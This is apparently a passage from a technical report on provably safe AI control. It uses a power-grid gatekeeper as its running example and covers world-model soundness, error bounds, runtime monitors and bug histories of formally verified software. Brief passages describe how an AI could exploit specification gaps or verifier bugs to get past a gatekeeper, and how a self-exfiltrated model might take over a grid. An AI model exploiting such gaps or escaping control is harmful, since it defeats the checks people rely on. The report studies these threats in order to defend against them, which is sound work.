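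| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | The controller never orders a plant above its rated output, whatever the grid does |

Level 5 works only for specifications that do not depend on how the world responds, so it cannot cover the frequency band. One system can use different levels for different parts, for example a stronger model of its machinery than of its customers.

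Engineers have written models by hand for aircraft and car controllers, where they know or control the environment. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that this would work for the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem. They suggest that language models could write the world model as a program in such cases. That model might reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audited it.

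### Sound abstraction

A model is a sound abstraction if every real behaviour is among those it allows. Let x be the real state of the grid and s a description of it in the model. Leaving out probabilities, the condition is:

if s describes x, and the world can move from x to x′, then the model lets s move to some s′ that describes x′

A proof that covers everything the model allows then also covers whatever really happens.

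A sound model can be vague. Suppose it only limits the rise in demand to between 0 and 300 megawatts in five minutes. A rise of 173 megawatts is consistent with the model, although the model did not predict that exact figure, and a battery that can supply 400 megawatts can cover any rise in that range. If demand rises by 450 megawatts, the model is wrong and the proof that the battery is sufficient no longer applies.

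### How small errors add up

Dalrymple and colleagues' bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ follows from multiplying probabilities. Suppose that at each step, a model that has been right so far is wrong with probability at most ε. Then the model is right at the first step with probability at least 1 − ε, at the first two with probability at least (1 − ε)², and at all n with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If it is right at every step, the proof applies and the policy is safe.

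The table uses an ε of one in a million and a controller that acts every five minutes.

| Steps | Time | Probability of staying safe, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.5 days | 0.999 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.5 years | 0.37 |

The grid's specification allowed a one-in-a-million chance of leaving the frequency band in the next hour, which is 12 steps. For the bound to support that figure, ε must be below about one in 12 million, even if the proof leaves no risk. Twelve million steps take 114 years. Engineers relying on observation alone would need about 340 years without a model error to be 95% confident that the rate was that low. The favourable estimate of the chance that a defective chip accepts a given bad proof was 3.5 × 10⁻⁸, less than half the permitted ε.

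The bound is pessimistic in counting every model error as harmful, but it assumes that ε holds in the situations the controller brings about. Engineers may estimate ε from ordinary days, while an AI searching for cheap ways to run the grid may find unusual states in which the model is much less accurate. Multiplying the probabilities across steps also requires ε to hold at each step given that nothing has gone wrong earlier. If engineers know only the average chance of error at each step, they can claim no more than 1 − nε, which is zero after a million steps.

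A model can also allow the right events but give them slightly wrong probabilities. According to *World Models in Pieces* (2026), an error of at most Δ in the transition probabilities changes the probability of success over n steps by at most nΔ. If Δ is one in a million, the change is at most 0.001 over a thousand steps, but over a million steps the bound is 1, which is useless because no probability can change by more than that.

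The damage a model's error does depends on more than the error's size. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves that an arbitrarily small error can reverse which action a model ranks best. A model can also get every transition wrong and still value every policy correctly. For example, a power grid model might always swap two identical batteries and still predict the frequency perfectly. A gatekeeper that requires a margin of safety is less exposed to small errors than a planner that picks the top-ranked action.

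### Model errors in tested systems

Formal methods for physical systems have typically assumed an accurate model, as *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes. In *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, Ishii (2026) measured how often a driving system met its model's assumptions.

Autoware is open-source software for self-driving cars. Ishii studied the part that steers and accelerates the car along a planned path. Ishii proved that, in a simplified model that allows any steering and acceleration within certain limits, the car stays within a narrow corridor around its path and has a suitable speed whenever it reaches its target point. Ishii then ran 163 driving tasks on a map of Tokyo's Shinjuku district in two simulators, and checked the model's premises in thousands of short stretches of driving. The table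 gives the results for tolerances of 0.2 metres and 0.8 metres per second.

| Outcome | Lightweight simulator | Simulator with a physics engine |
|---|---|---|
| Premises held, car reached the target | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Premises held, car missed the target | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Premises failed at the start | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| Premises failed later, car reached the target | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Premises failed later, car missed the target | 5.7% | 10.3% |

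The model was reliable while its assumptions held, but they failed in about 16% of stretches in one simulator and 23% in the other. When they failed partway through a stretch, the car usually missed its target. A miss means the car was outside the tolerance, which is much less serious than a crash.

The lightweight simulator uses a simplified car model much like the one the proof assumes, so the other simulator's more realistic physics may explain part of its higher failure rate. A real car could differ from both models. The figures exclude 7 tasks in the first simulator and 19 in the second that produced no logs because planning or control failed.

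In robot control, researchers sometimes prove a controller safe for one model and test the controller on an easier one. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026) describes a common version of this mistake, in which researchers use a safety formula that depends only on the robot's distance from an obstacle, claim that it works for robots with momentum, and then test it on a model that stops as soon as its commands stop. A real robot moving toward a wall at 2 metres per second needs 2 metres to stop if it can brake at 1 metre per second squared, but the formula would still count it as safe at 1.5 metres from the wall.

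AI systems can now write both the model and the proof. *Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows how a correct proof can rest on a wrong model. The system it describes explores an unfamiliar computer game, infers the rules and formalises them in Lean. The researchers set the action budget in two game levels one unit below the minimum needed to win. In all six runs, the system proved that its model allowed no win within the budget, and Lean's kernel accepted the proof.

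But two of the proofs overstated the minimum number of units needed to win. One gave 20 instead of 19 because the AI had missed a way of collecting fuel. The other gave 47 when the answer, by the system's own way of counting, was 37, because the AI had attributed a blocked shot to limited range instead of terrain. Both proofs were valid for the rules the AI had written. If a grid model left out an easy way to cause a blackout, a proof based on it could be wrong in the same way.

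When the researchers told the system only that a more efficient win existed, it corrected both models within four more attempts. A grid operator might not get such a hint until after an accident. The researchers could also check the proofs against every relevant move in the game's program, and they found that five of the six could be extended to the real game. The same check wouldn't be possible for a power grid, because nobody can list every way a power grid could behave.

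A proof can at least help people find a faulty rule. Pan and colleagues planted one wrong rule in a model of a game and asked Claude to find a case where the model differed from the game. Claude succeeded in 16 of 42 runs. It succeeded in 29 when it also had a list of the rules the proof used, and in 30 when the researchers told it which rule was wrong.

Software checks alone reveal little about how faithfully a world model represents its subject. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, asked five language models to formalise nine small games, three times each. Of the 135 results, 134 were internally consistent, but only 28 exactly matched the researchers' reference models. Some of the differences may be legitimate, because people can describe the same game in more or less detail.

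For the games, the AI models mostly added structure. For example, Claude Opus 5 invented bids that one game explicitly excluded. In open-ended situations, four of the five models mostly left out structure the researchers expected. Omitting a real possibility makes a world model unsound for a safety proof, while adding extra ones can make it vaguer but still sound.

### The dispute over modelling the world

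Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that safety proofs would apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Dickson also doubted that anyone could collect complete enough data about the world's initial state. In one of Dickson's examples, the engineers of NASA's Perseverance lander had a guarantee about the onboard software, but no guarantee that the landing on Mars would succeed or that the computer had no defective transistors.

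Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, replies that a model has to be sound but doesn't have to be exact. It can put a 50-degree upper limit on a temperature without predicting its value, and it can start from a range of initial states instead of a perfect measurement. This answers the objection in principle, but the engineers still need evidence that the temperature stays below 50 degrees.

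The two sides disagree most clearly about machines that make DNA. Dickson argues that predicting whether a virus is harmful would require simulating an entire human body. Ammann suggests a more cautious test that would model each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells and reject the virus if any pair could help it enter a cell. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

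Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, is more sceptical. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that proving DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds's more general objection is that even with a proof relative to a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent that time identifying threats and asking why each would or would not be a problem.

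Omohundro, who also wants proofs about hardware, answers in a comment on Ammann's essay that the DNA proposal never required a model of the human body. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and engineers would prove that the machine makes nothing else. They would need to model only the machine, which they can design to be easy to verify, much as chip designers follow rules that keep circuits predictable. This is a strong reply for DNA machines, though the board still has to judge the biology. It helps less with a grid, which depends on weather and customer behavior that the operator cannot redesign.

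Physics could also provide the foundation for a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that current theories are completely accurate in certain domains, so a proof could require the system to stay within those domains. They acknowledge that the computation would be immense and suggest building the model from layers of approximation, as when physicists treat a fluid as a collection of molecules. Engineers would also have to establish when each approximation stops working, because knowing the physical laws is not enough to determine this.

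They also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. But the AI might keep its model in a form that nobody can audit. It also needs to predict only what its plan involves, whereas a guarantee has to cover everything that could go wrong. They reply more convincingly that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that an explicit model lets people inspect them.

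Ammann limits the proposal to areas that scientists understand well and where chaotic dynamics do not dominate, which include electricity grids and supply chains but not chatbots. Another commenter on the essay, apparently Hatfield-Dodds, complains that advocates describe narrow uses when asked what is feasible and advanced AI in general when asked why it matters. The commenter calls the claim that useful sound models are feasible "risible" and asks for a demonstration. The complaint is fair when applied to a general guarantee against harm. For a grid, it remains to be shown how cautious the model has to be and whether a controller that relies on it would still be useful.

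### What cautious models cost

Engineers can widen the ranges in a model, which is called over-approximation. If they allow demand to rise by 600 megawatts in five minutes instead of 300, the proof also covers the evening when it rose by 450. But the 400-megawatt battery can't cover a 600-megawatt rise, so the operator has to keep another power station running. A wider range protects against a wrong number, but not against an effect the engineers left out, such as a fault that disconnects the battery just as demand rises.

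People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that an accurate model of human behaviour would itself be a form of general AI. They suggest using a nondeterministic model, which lists what people might do without assigning probabilities, and proving that the system is safe in each case.

Suppose the grid serves ten million households, each with a 2-kilowatt kettle. If a model puts no limits on how people behave, it must include the case where all the kettles come on at once, adding 20,000 megawatts. A second model assumes that each household has an independent 1% chance of switching on its kettle in a given five minutes, so the total will almost always be within 4 megawatts of 200. Running the grid on the second model is far cheaper. But if one household in ten makes tea at half-time in a football final, demand rises by 2,000 megawatts. The households are no longer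 acting independently, so the proof fails when the grid is under most strain.

Engineers could choose a limit between these extremes, such as 3,000 megawatts, but they would need evidence that demand never exceeds it. Ammann accepts that the approach suits human behaviour only where something like the law of large numbers makes the total predictable.

The same trade-off appears in driving. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) studies shields, which are programs that block a controller's unsafe actions, in a car driving near pedestrians. Shields designed for the worst case can make the car overly cautious. If a pedestrian might step out at any moment, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared can be going no faster than about 13 km/h one metre from the pedestrian if it is to stop in time, even with instant reactions. Shields based on probabilities allow more useful driving but give a weaker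 guarantee.

Ammann's more extreme proposal would require AI that might manipulate people to prove that its answer is both correct and the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, so its choice would convey at most one bit of information. This avoids the need to model human psychology, but it excludes most of what people ask AI to do, such as giving advice or writing.

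### Monitors and fallbacks

A runtime monitor compares what happens with what the model allows, and switches to a safer controller when they disagree. The commenter who called useful sound models risible supports monitoring but argues that it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. But the guarantee depends on the model, and a monitor can detect when the model no longer applies.

Pan and colleagues' results suggest that this can work well in simple settings. When they changed the rules of one game, the AI's model rejected all 4,031 of the altered moves. But in another game it also rejected 0.05% to 0.53% of valid moves. At those rates, a monitor checking the grid every five minutes would raise roughly 50 to 560 false alarms a year, each handing control to the less efficient backup.

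A monitor that catches most model errors in time greatly improves the earlier bound. Suppose the model is wrong once in a million steps, and the monitor and backup prevent harm in 99% of those cases. Harmful errors then occur at most once in 100 million steps, and the probability of staying safe for a million steps rises from at least 0.37 to at least 0.99. The 99% is an assumption. Ishii checked recordings after each drive, so the study does not show whether an alarm would have come early enough for the car to recover.

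Engineers can reduce the timing problem with a design called black-box simplex, which Ammann recommends. The system checks a short way ahead that the grid will stay in a state from which the backup can recover, and switches to the backup before the grid could leave those states. Engineers therefore do not have to prove that the advanced controller will always be safe. The short horizon also gives the model less time to drift from reality. But the check still relies on the model, so a sudden change that the model excludes could make recovery impossible before the next check.

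A monitor also depends on its sensors. If a frequency meter sticks, its readings may still match the model while the real frequency falls. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026) makes the same point about safety filters for robots, whose guarantees are only as reliable as the estimate of the robot's state and the assumptions in the model.

The backup must be safe too. *Safe-ROS* (2025) describes a robot for inspecting nuclear sites, with a separate, formally verified safety system that can stop it. Stopping does not help if the robot is already in a hazardous place. The proof also covers only the safety system's decisions, not the robot's behaviour in the real world. A grid operator cannot simply stop the grid, so the backup has to keep balancing supply and demand. If the engineers proved the backup safe assuming the same 300-megawatt limit on demand, a rise of 450 megawatts would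 invalidate both proofs.

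## Where verified systems have failed in practice

Nobody has put a proof-checking gatekeeper in charge of a power grid, so there is no record of how one fails. But people have used verified compilers, operating-system kernels and cryptographic libraries for years and have found bugs in them. Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that even the compiler CompCert and the kernel seL4 had bugs, despite extensive peer review. Keles argues that a machine-checked proof needs no human review, but the definitions, the model of the system and the prover all do. The bug reports show how often each of these was at fault, and they also show many failures in unverified code next to the verified part.

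### Three distributed systems

A distributed system can store copies of the same data on several servers so that it keeps working when one crashes. The servers follow a protocol to keep their copies consistent, and such protocols are hard to implement. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three implementations with machine-checked proofs. IronFleet and Verdi make a group of servers behave like a single one. Chapar is a data store that should never show a user an effect without its cause.

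The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs. They read the code and specifications, wrote test cases, and ran the servers while a fuzzer duplicated and reordered network packets, cut disk writes short and returned false system errors. They also checked whether a bug in one system occurred in the others. They found 16 bugs:

| System | Specification | Verification tools | Unverified interface code | Protocol |
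|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Verdi | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Chapar | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 11 | 0 |

The interface code connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Nine of its 11 bugs could make servers crash or hang. In Verdi, a client could put a line break inside a request, and the server would run the text after the break as a separate command. A gatekeeper with this bug could check one command but send two commands to the grid.

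Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers communicated over UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicated old update could overwrite a newer one. The developers replied that the guarantee holds whenever the assumption does. They suggested fixing the code, for example by acknowledging each packet, and modeling the network more realistically.

IronFleet's specification did not require the servers to carry out each request exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the duplicate filter by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification, even though it could now add two to a counter when a client asked it to add one. The developers did not consider this a bug, because their definition of correctness did not include exactly-once execution. In Chapar, a check in an example program always passed because it tested a condition that the program had just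 established.

The worst failure in the verification tools resulted from two bugs. The prover supplied with IronFleet could not start because it came with incompatible libraries. A build tool then processed the verifier's first message, skipped the next one, which reported the crash, and reported success. Any program would therefore have passed, even one that asserted something false. None of the tool bugs was in the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs.

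The researchers found no errors in the protocols themselves. By contrast, a year of bug reports for four unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. The totals are not comparable, because the unverified systems are larger and have far more users. Still, Fonseca and colleagues plausibly attribute the difference to the fact that verified code violates its proven properties only if a programming mistake coincides with a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier, while in unverified code the programming mistake is enough.

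### CompCert

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor, so a compiler bug can make a correct program behave incorrectly. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers: five open-source, five commercial and CompCert. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

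Six of CompCert's wrong translations came from its front end, which reads the C code and had not been proved correct at the time. One test program checked whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that can only be 0 or 1. The compiled program evaluated the comparison as false, as it would if the processor treated −1 as the unsigned number 4,294,967,295.

Two other bugs arose because CompCert's PowerPC model didn't limit the size of constants. They did little damage because the assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected constants that were too large. The researchers also found a handful of crashes.

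Researchers using Csmith tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no errors in its optimisation stage, where all the other compilers they tested had some. This result does not cover floating-point numbers, text strings or recursive functions, because Csmith did not generate them. The researchers did find bugs in CompCert's front end, and its main developer responded partly by extending the proof to more of that code. By early 2011, they could no longer find a wrong translation in the development version using Csmith.

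### Bugs reported in 2025 and 2026

Recent cases follow a similar pattern. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file-compression program, and proved in Lean that compressing and then decompressing any file under a gigabyte returns the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on it in April 2026. The blogger removed the proofs and documentation so that they would not deter the agent from searching, then told a Claude agent to find vulnerabilities. The agent ran about 106 million tests and found no memory errors in the verified code.

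It did find two bugs elsewhere. The code that opens ZIP archives, which had no proof, accepted the file size an archive declared without checking it. A 156-byte archive could declare a size of several exabytes and crash the program. The second bug was in Lean's runtime, the code that manages memory for every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. If n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wrapped round to 23, so the program could write far past the end of the reserved space. Lean (2026) released a fix on 14 April.

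seL4's proofs apply to particular configurations, meaning a type of processor and a set of options. The critical bug that seL4 (2025) fixed in November 2025 could crash the whole system, but only in unverified configurations. In July 2026, seL4 (2026) fixed two flaws that did affect verified ones:

- A program could keep its permission for a piece of memory after unmapping it, and then ask the kernel to tidy the processor's cache for that memory. The kernel did not check whether the memory was still mapped, so the request could crash the system.
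- On some ARM processors, switching between programs could leak or overwrite the value of one register.

The proofs assume that cache maintenance and switching work correctly, so neither flaw contradicts them. Trustworthy Systems, the group that created seL4, had these low-level parts reviewed by hand but warns that they may still contain faults. The same release fixed a vulnerability that let an attacker run code inside the kernel in an unverified configuration. For the next release, the developers audited code that the proofs do not cover, and they credit the AI company Anthropic with reporting several of the problems.

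The most disputed case is libcrux, a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, including one that made decryption fail in the messaging app Signal. Of the other four, three came from wrong specifications and one from a false proof.

One of the wrong specifications concerned ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to resist quantum computers. To decompress a d-bit number x, the standard calculates 3329x / 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest integer. In integer arithmetic, a program does this by adding half the divisor and then rounding down:

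decompress(x) = ⌊(3329x + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋

The specification added 1,664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹. The constant 1,664 is correct for compression, which divides by 3,329. For d = 4 and x = 0, the faulty formula gives 104 instead of 0.

The program used the correct formula, so an attempt to prove that it matched the specification should have failed. But nobody had completed that check. According to *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), published by Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, the build settings made the verifier accept the relevant module without checking it. The settings also made it accept a lemma stating that 12-bit values, which go up to 4,095, fit into a single bit. The project's documentation listed the module containing that lemma as fully verified.

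Bhargavan (2026), replying to earlier criticism on Cryspen's behalf in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, said that nobody had found a bug in libcrux's verified code. Symbolic Software published its three ML-KEM findings the same day. Bhargavan's statement is still true if "code" means the program that users run, which was correct in all three cases, but the proofs did not ensure that it was correct.

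Bhargavan gives a longer record for HACL*, an older library that Firefox and Linux use. It has 245,000 lines of verified source, from which tools generate 135,000 lines of code. Over nine years, people found two bugs in its specifications and more in 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code, about 1% of the size of the generated code. To fix the specification bugs, the developers had to change the programs as well as the proofs, so the original proofs had apparently certified incorrect programs.

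Translation tools can also break the connection between a proof and a program. Cryspen's developers write in Rust, and a tool called hax translates their code into the verifier's language. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) identifies places where the translation changes what the code means, so a correct proof may not apply to the original code.

AI agents wrote both the proofs and the specifications for the solver checkers described in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026). Independent reviewers found defects in the specifications, some inherited from published standards. The paper recommends verifying the code that outputs the checker's result as well, since a correct check is useless if the program prints the wrong answer.

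A proof about a design gives less protection than a proof about the code. Researchers proved the Raft protocol correct long ago, yet the software-testing company Antithesis has found bugs in every major implementation it has tested. Programmers had changed the protocol to make it faster or added features that the proof did not cover. *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (Padhye and Wayne, Antithesis, 2026) describes using Claude to derive formal models from two widely used Raft libraries. Testing and proof attempts then exposed bugs in the code and gaps in the models. By contrast, Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol errors in Verdi's implementation of Raft, where the proof covers the code.

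### Failures by link

The table counts the bugs that these reports assign to a link. It leaves out CompCert's crashes and the bugs in HACL*'s connecting code, for which the sources give no exact number. It also leaves out the Raft libraries, which nobody had verified, and soundness bugs found by testing verifiers alone.

| Link at fault | Bugs | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 7 | libcrux 3, HACL* 2, IronFleet 1, Chapar 1 |
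| Environment model | 4 | CompCert 2, seL4 2 |
| Verifier and its tools | 4 | IronFleet 3, libcrux 1 |
| Unverified code | 30 | libcrux and hpke-rs 9, Verdi 8, CompCert 6, Chapar 3, seL4 2, lean-zip 2 |
| Hardware | 0 | None, though seL4 (2018) added defences against Meltdown and Spectre |

Unverified code accounts for two thirds of the 45 bugs. In a power grid's gatekeeper, the equivalent code would read the meters, unpack the AI's certificate and pass the approved command to the grid.

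Whether a bug belongs under unverified code or the environment model is partly a matter of choice. Chapar's developers could have fixed either their code or their model of the network. One Verdi crash occurred in code generated from a verified program, which ran out of memory because the proof did not model memory limits. Counting all 11 interface bugs from Fonseca and colleagues' study under the environment model would raise that row from 4 to 15 and lower unverified code from 30 to 19, which would still be the highest count.

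The links also differ in how much harm their bugs did. None of the five specification and tool bugs in that study made a server return a wrong answer, because the servers happened not to need the protection those bugs removed.

### How far the table can be trusted

The count of zero hardware failures is weak evidence, because the studies hardly looked for them. Fonseca and colleagues excluded hardware from their study. Yang and colleagues ran their largest experiment, a million random programs on versions of two other compilers, on 20 machines with one processor each. At Alibaba's rate of one processor in 29,000 failing after entering service, the chance that any of the 20 was defective is about 0.07%. At SIGARCH's higher rate, it is 2%. Even if a processor had miscalculated, an error that nobody could reproduce would have been hard to report as a bug and harder to trace to the chip.

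The sample is also small and uneven. Verdi and two Cryspen libraries accounted for 17 of the 30 bugs in unverified code. Verdi was a research prototype, and libcrux was a pre-release version. The Cryspen figures come from a critic in a public quarrel with the company, although the faulty formula is easy to check by hand. More mature systems might have fewer bugs in their connecting code. However, experts wrote and reviewed most of the older systems. Keles guesses that AI has increased the volume of "formally verified software" about a thousandfold, and much of the new software will not get the same scrutiny.

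Most of the tests were not adversarial. Csmith generates programs at random, and networks lose packets by accident. The lean-zip experiment was closer to a real attack, and there too the attacker succeeded only outside the proofs. IronFleet's incomplete specification was harmless because no programmer had made the mistake it allowed. But an AI trying to get past a gatekeeper can look for such a gap and take the action it allows, so gaps that rarely matter in ordinary software could become the easiest way through.

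None of these systems was an AI acting in the open world, so their record probably makes specifications and models look more reliable than they would be for a guaranteed-safe AI. Reviewers could recognise the error in the ML-KEM specification because an official standard gives the right formula, and the error in CompCert's model because the processor has a manual. Without such a reference, similar errors could go uncounted.

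A bug count also doesn't show how often each bug has an effect. In Ishii's driving study, the model's assumptions failed in 16% to 23% of short stretches of driving, but those failures would appear in this table as a few errors in the environment model.

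## Where more verification effort reduces risk most

To decide where to spend next year's budget, the grid operator needs to know how likely each link is to fail in service and how quickly spending lowers that probability, which a count of bugs doesn't show. Nobody has measured both for a whole assurance chain, so the grid's figures in the examples here are assumptions.

### Adding up the links

Let p be the proven bound on the probability of harm over a year. Let h, v, s and w be the probabilities that the hardware, verifier, specification and world model fail in that year. Then:

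P(harm) ≤ p + h + v + s + w

This holds whether or not the links fail independently. Suppose a heatwave makes a chip miscalculate and also pushes demand outside its modelled range. The sum counts the heatwave under both h and w, so the overlap can only make the total too high.

Suppose p is one in a million, h is 0.0001, v is 0.001, s is 0.005 and w is 0.01. The chance that at least one link fails is then at least 0.01, because the world model fails that often, and at most 0.0161. The operator therefore knows this chance to within a factor of about 1.6 without knowing how the failures are related.

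### When the argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, made a more general point about very small probabilities. An expert who calculates such a probability is really giving the chance of disaster if the argument behind the calculation is sound. The theory could be wrong, the model could be wrong, or someone could have slipped in the arithmetic. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then:

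P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the calculated risk of a disaster is one in a billion, one in a thousand such calculations rests on a flawed argument, and the disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening when the argument is flawed. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the calculated risk. Ord and colleagues tested this reasoning on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, and concluded that its risks were larger than the official estimates.

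The collider could be safe even if the argument for its safety was wrong, which is why the formula includes P(X | not A). Similarly, many grid actions with faulty proofs would do no harm.

A machine-checked proof removes most slips in the reasoning, but the sum of link risks is itself an argument and may leave something out. For example, it has no term for a technician who bypasses the gatekeeper during maintenance and forgets to reconnect it. The operator should add a term u for failures that nobody listed. If u is 0.002, it is 20 times the hardware risk in the example. Work on the chips would not reduce u, though an outside review or an emergency drill might.

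### The return on the next million pounds

Effort usually has diminishing returns. A simple way to represent this is to suppose that a link with initial risk r has this risk after the operator spends e million pounds on it:

r × exp(−k × e)

The constant k measures how quickly spending reduces a link's risk. A million pounds removes about 5% of the risk if k is 0.05, and 86% if k is 2. The marginal return at the start is k × r per million pounds.

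| Link | Initial risk r | k | Starting rate, k × r | Saved by the first £1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.00049 |
| Hardware, lower estimate | 0.0001 | 2 | 0.0002 | 0.000086 |
| Hardware, higher estimate | 0.001 | 2 | 0.002 | 0.00086 |

With the lower estimate, the total hardware risk is 0.0001, which is the most that hardware work can remove. The starting rate of risk reduction for hardware is larger than this total, but it falls quickly as the operator puts in more effort.

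With the higher estimate, the world model is ten times more likely to fail than the hardware, but the first million reduces risk more if the operator spends it on hardware. With the lower estimate, the world model is the better investment, even though spending reduces its risk forty times more slowly, proportionally. The first dollar reduces risk equally in either place when the hardware risk is 0.00025.

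The link where the first pound reduces risk most may still need only a small part of the budget. Suppose the hardware risk is 0.001 and the operator can divide the money freely. The best split of £1 million is about £700,000 for hardware and £300,000 for the world model. With £10 million, hardware should get only £920,000, because that removes most of its risk. If the hardware risk is 0.0001, the first £18 million should all go to the world model.

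Sharing the cost can reverse that last result. A world model built for one grid is of little use for another, but a hundred operators could all use the same verified processor. Each would pay £10,000 towards a million-pound proof that lowered the hardware risk by 0.000086. The same £10,000 would lower the world-model risk by only 0.000005. It may therefore make sense for a public funder to pay for chip verification even if it doesn't for a buyer acting alone.

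Uncertainty about r can also favour spending on hardware. Suppose the engineers think there is a 90% chance that the hardware risk is 0.00001 and a 10% chance that it is 0.01. The average is about 0.001, so the operator should spend on hardware first even though its risk is probably negligible. If £50,000 of fault-injection tests could settle which figure is right, the operator should pay for those tests before anything else, because there is a 90% chance they would show that the rest of the money should be spent elsewhere.

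World-model risk may not fall towards zero as the formula assumes, because better measurements of demand cannot remove the risk from an effect that nobody has thought of. If such effects account for 0.008 of the world model's 0.01 risk, spending can reduce only the remaining 0.002, and the starting rate of reduction falls to 0.0001. Hardware then comes first even with the lower estimate.

Finally, k depends on the remedy as well as the link. Suppose the hardware risk of 0.001 consists of 0.0006 from defective chips, 0.0003 from tampering and 0.0001 from design errors. A proof of the chip's design can reduce the risk by at most 0.0001, however cheap it is. A second machine might cost £20,000 and remove nine tenths of the risk from defects, a reduction of 0.00054. In that case the operator should spend on hardware before the world model, but on a second machine rather than on verification.

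### When an attacker picks the link

The sum assumes that each link's failure rate does not depend on how strong the other links are. But an attacker looks for the cheapest way in. Suppose it would cost £50,000 to tamper with a frequency meter in an unguarded substation, £300,000 to find and exploit a bug in the gatekeeper's unverified code, and £40 million to hide a back door in its processor.

If the operator makes the processor ten times harder to corrupt, the attacker still needs only £50,000 to corrupt a meter. If the operator instead guards the meters so well that corrupting one costs £2 million, the attacker will target the code, which costs £300,000. Any further spending on the meters is wasted until someone fixes the code. Securing a link therefore raises this attacker's costs only while that link is the cheapest to attack.

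Several things soften this all-or-nothing result:

- Attackers differ. An employee of a chip factory might find the processor cheapest. An AI that submits certificates could search for verifier bugs for the price of computing time, but might have no means of reaching a substation.
- An attack can need several steps. If the gatekeeper compares three meters, the attacker has to corrupt at least two, and the costs add up.
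- Attackers do not always know which link is weakest, so some will waste money on a strong one.

An operator can address the first point by estimating the easiest route for each kind of attacker and weighting it by how likely that attacker is. Chip security then has some value as long as at least one plausible attacker would target the chip.

Expensive routes become relevant when the attacker is more capable. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* suggests that superintelligent AI could justify almost any amount of hardening. It gives the example of a model that has copied itself out of its developer's control, which would have more trouble taking over if the power grid were hardened beyond what weaker threats would justify. That is a good reason to care about the £40 million route through the processor eventually, but the operator would still have to close the £50,000 and £300,000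 routes first.

### What AI has done to the cost of proof

Measuring k directly would mean measuring a link's risk before and after a known amount of work. The available evidence is mostly about costs, which give part of the answer.

According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the seL4 kernel took 20 person-years to verify. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, writes that the kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and that the proofs linking the code to its specification take up about 165,000 lines, or about 200,000 with libraries and other supporting material. When the developers later added one feature, they needed about one more person-year to repair the proofs.

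If we assume that a person-year cost £100,000 and that the original proof removed 90% of the risk from kernel bugs, then the proof cost £2 million and k was about 1.2. If AI made an equally good proof for a tenth of the price, k would be about 12.

Recent projects suggest that formal verification now takes much less effort than it used to. Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The proofs total 180 million lines, about 900 times the length of the seL4 proofs (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

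OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the researchers used software to turn each of the libraries' existing fuzz tests into a formal specification. Claude then had to prove that no input up to a certain size could cause a failure. Each compiled program had around 18,000 machine instructions and needed about 600,000 lines of proof. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

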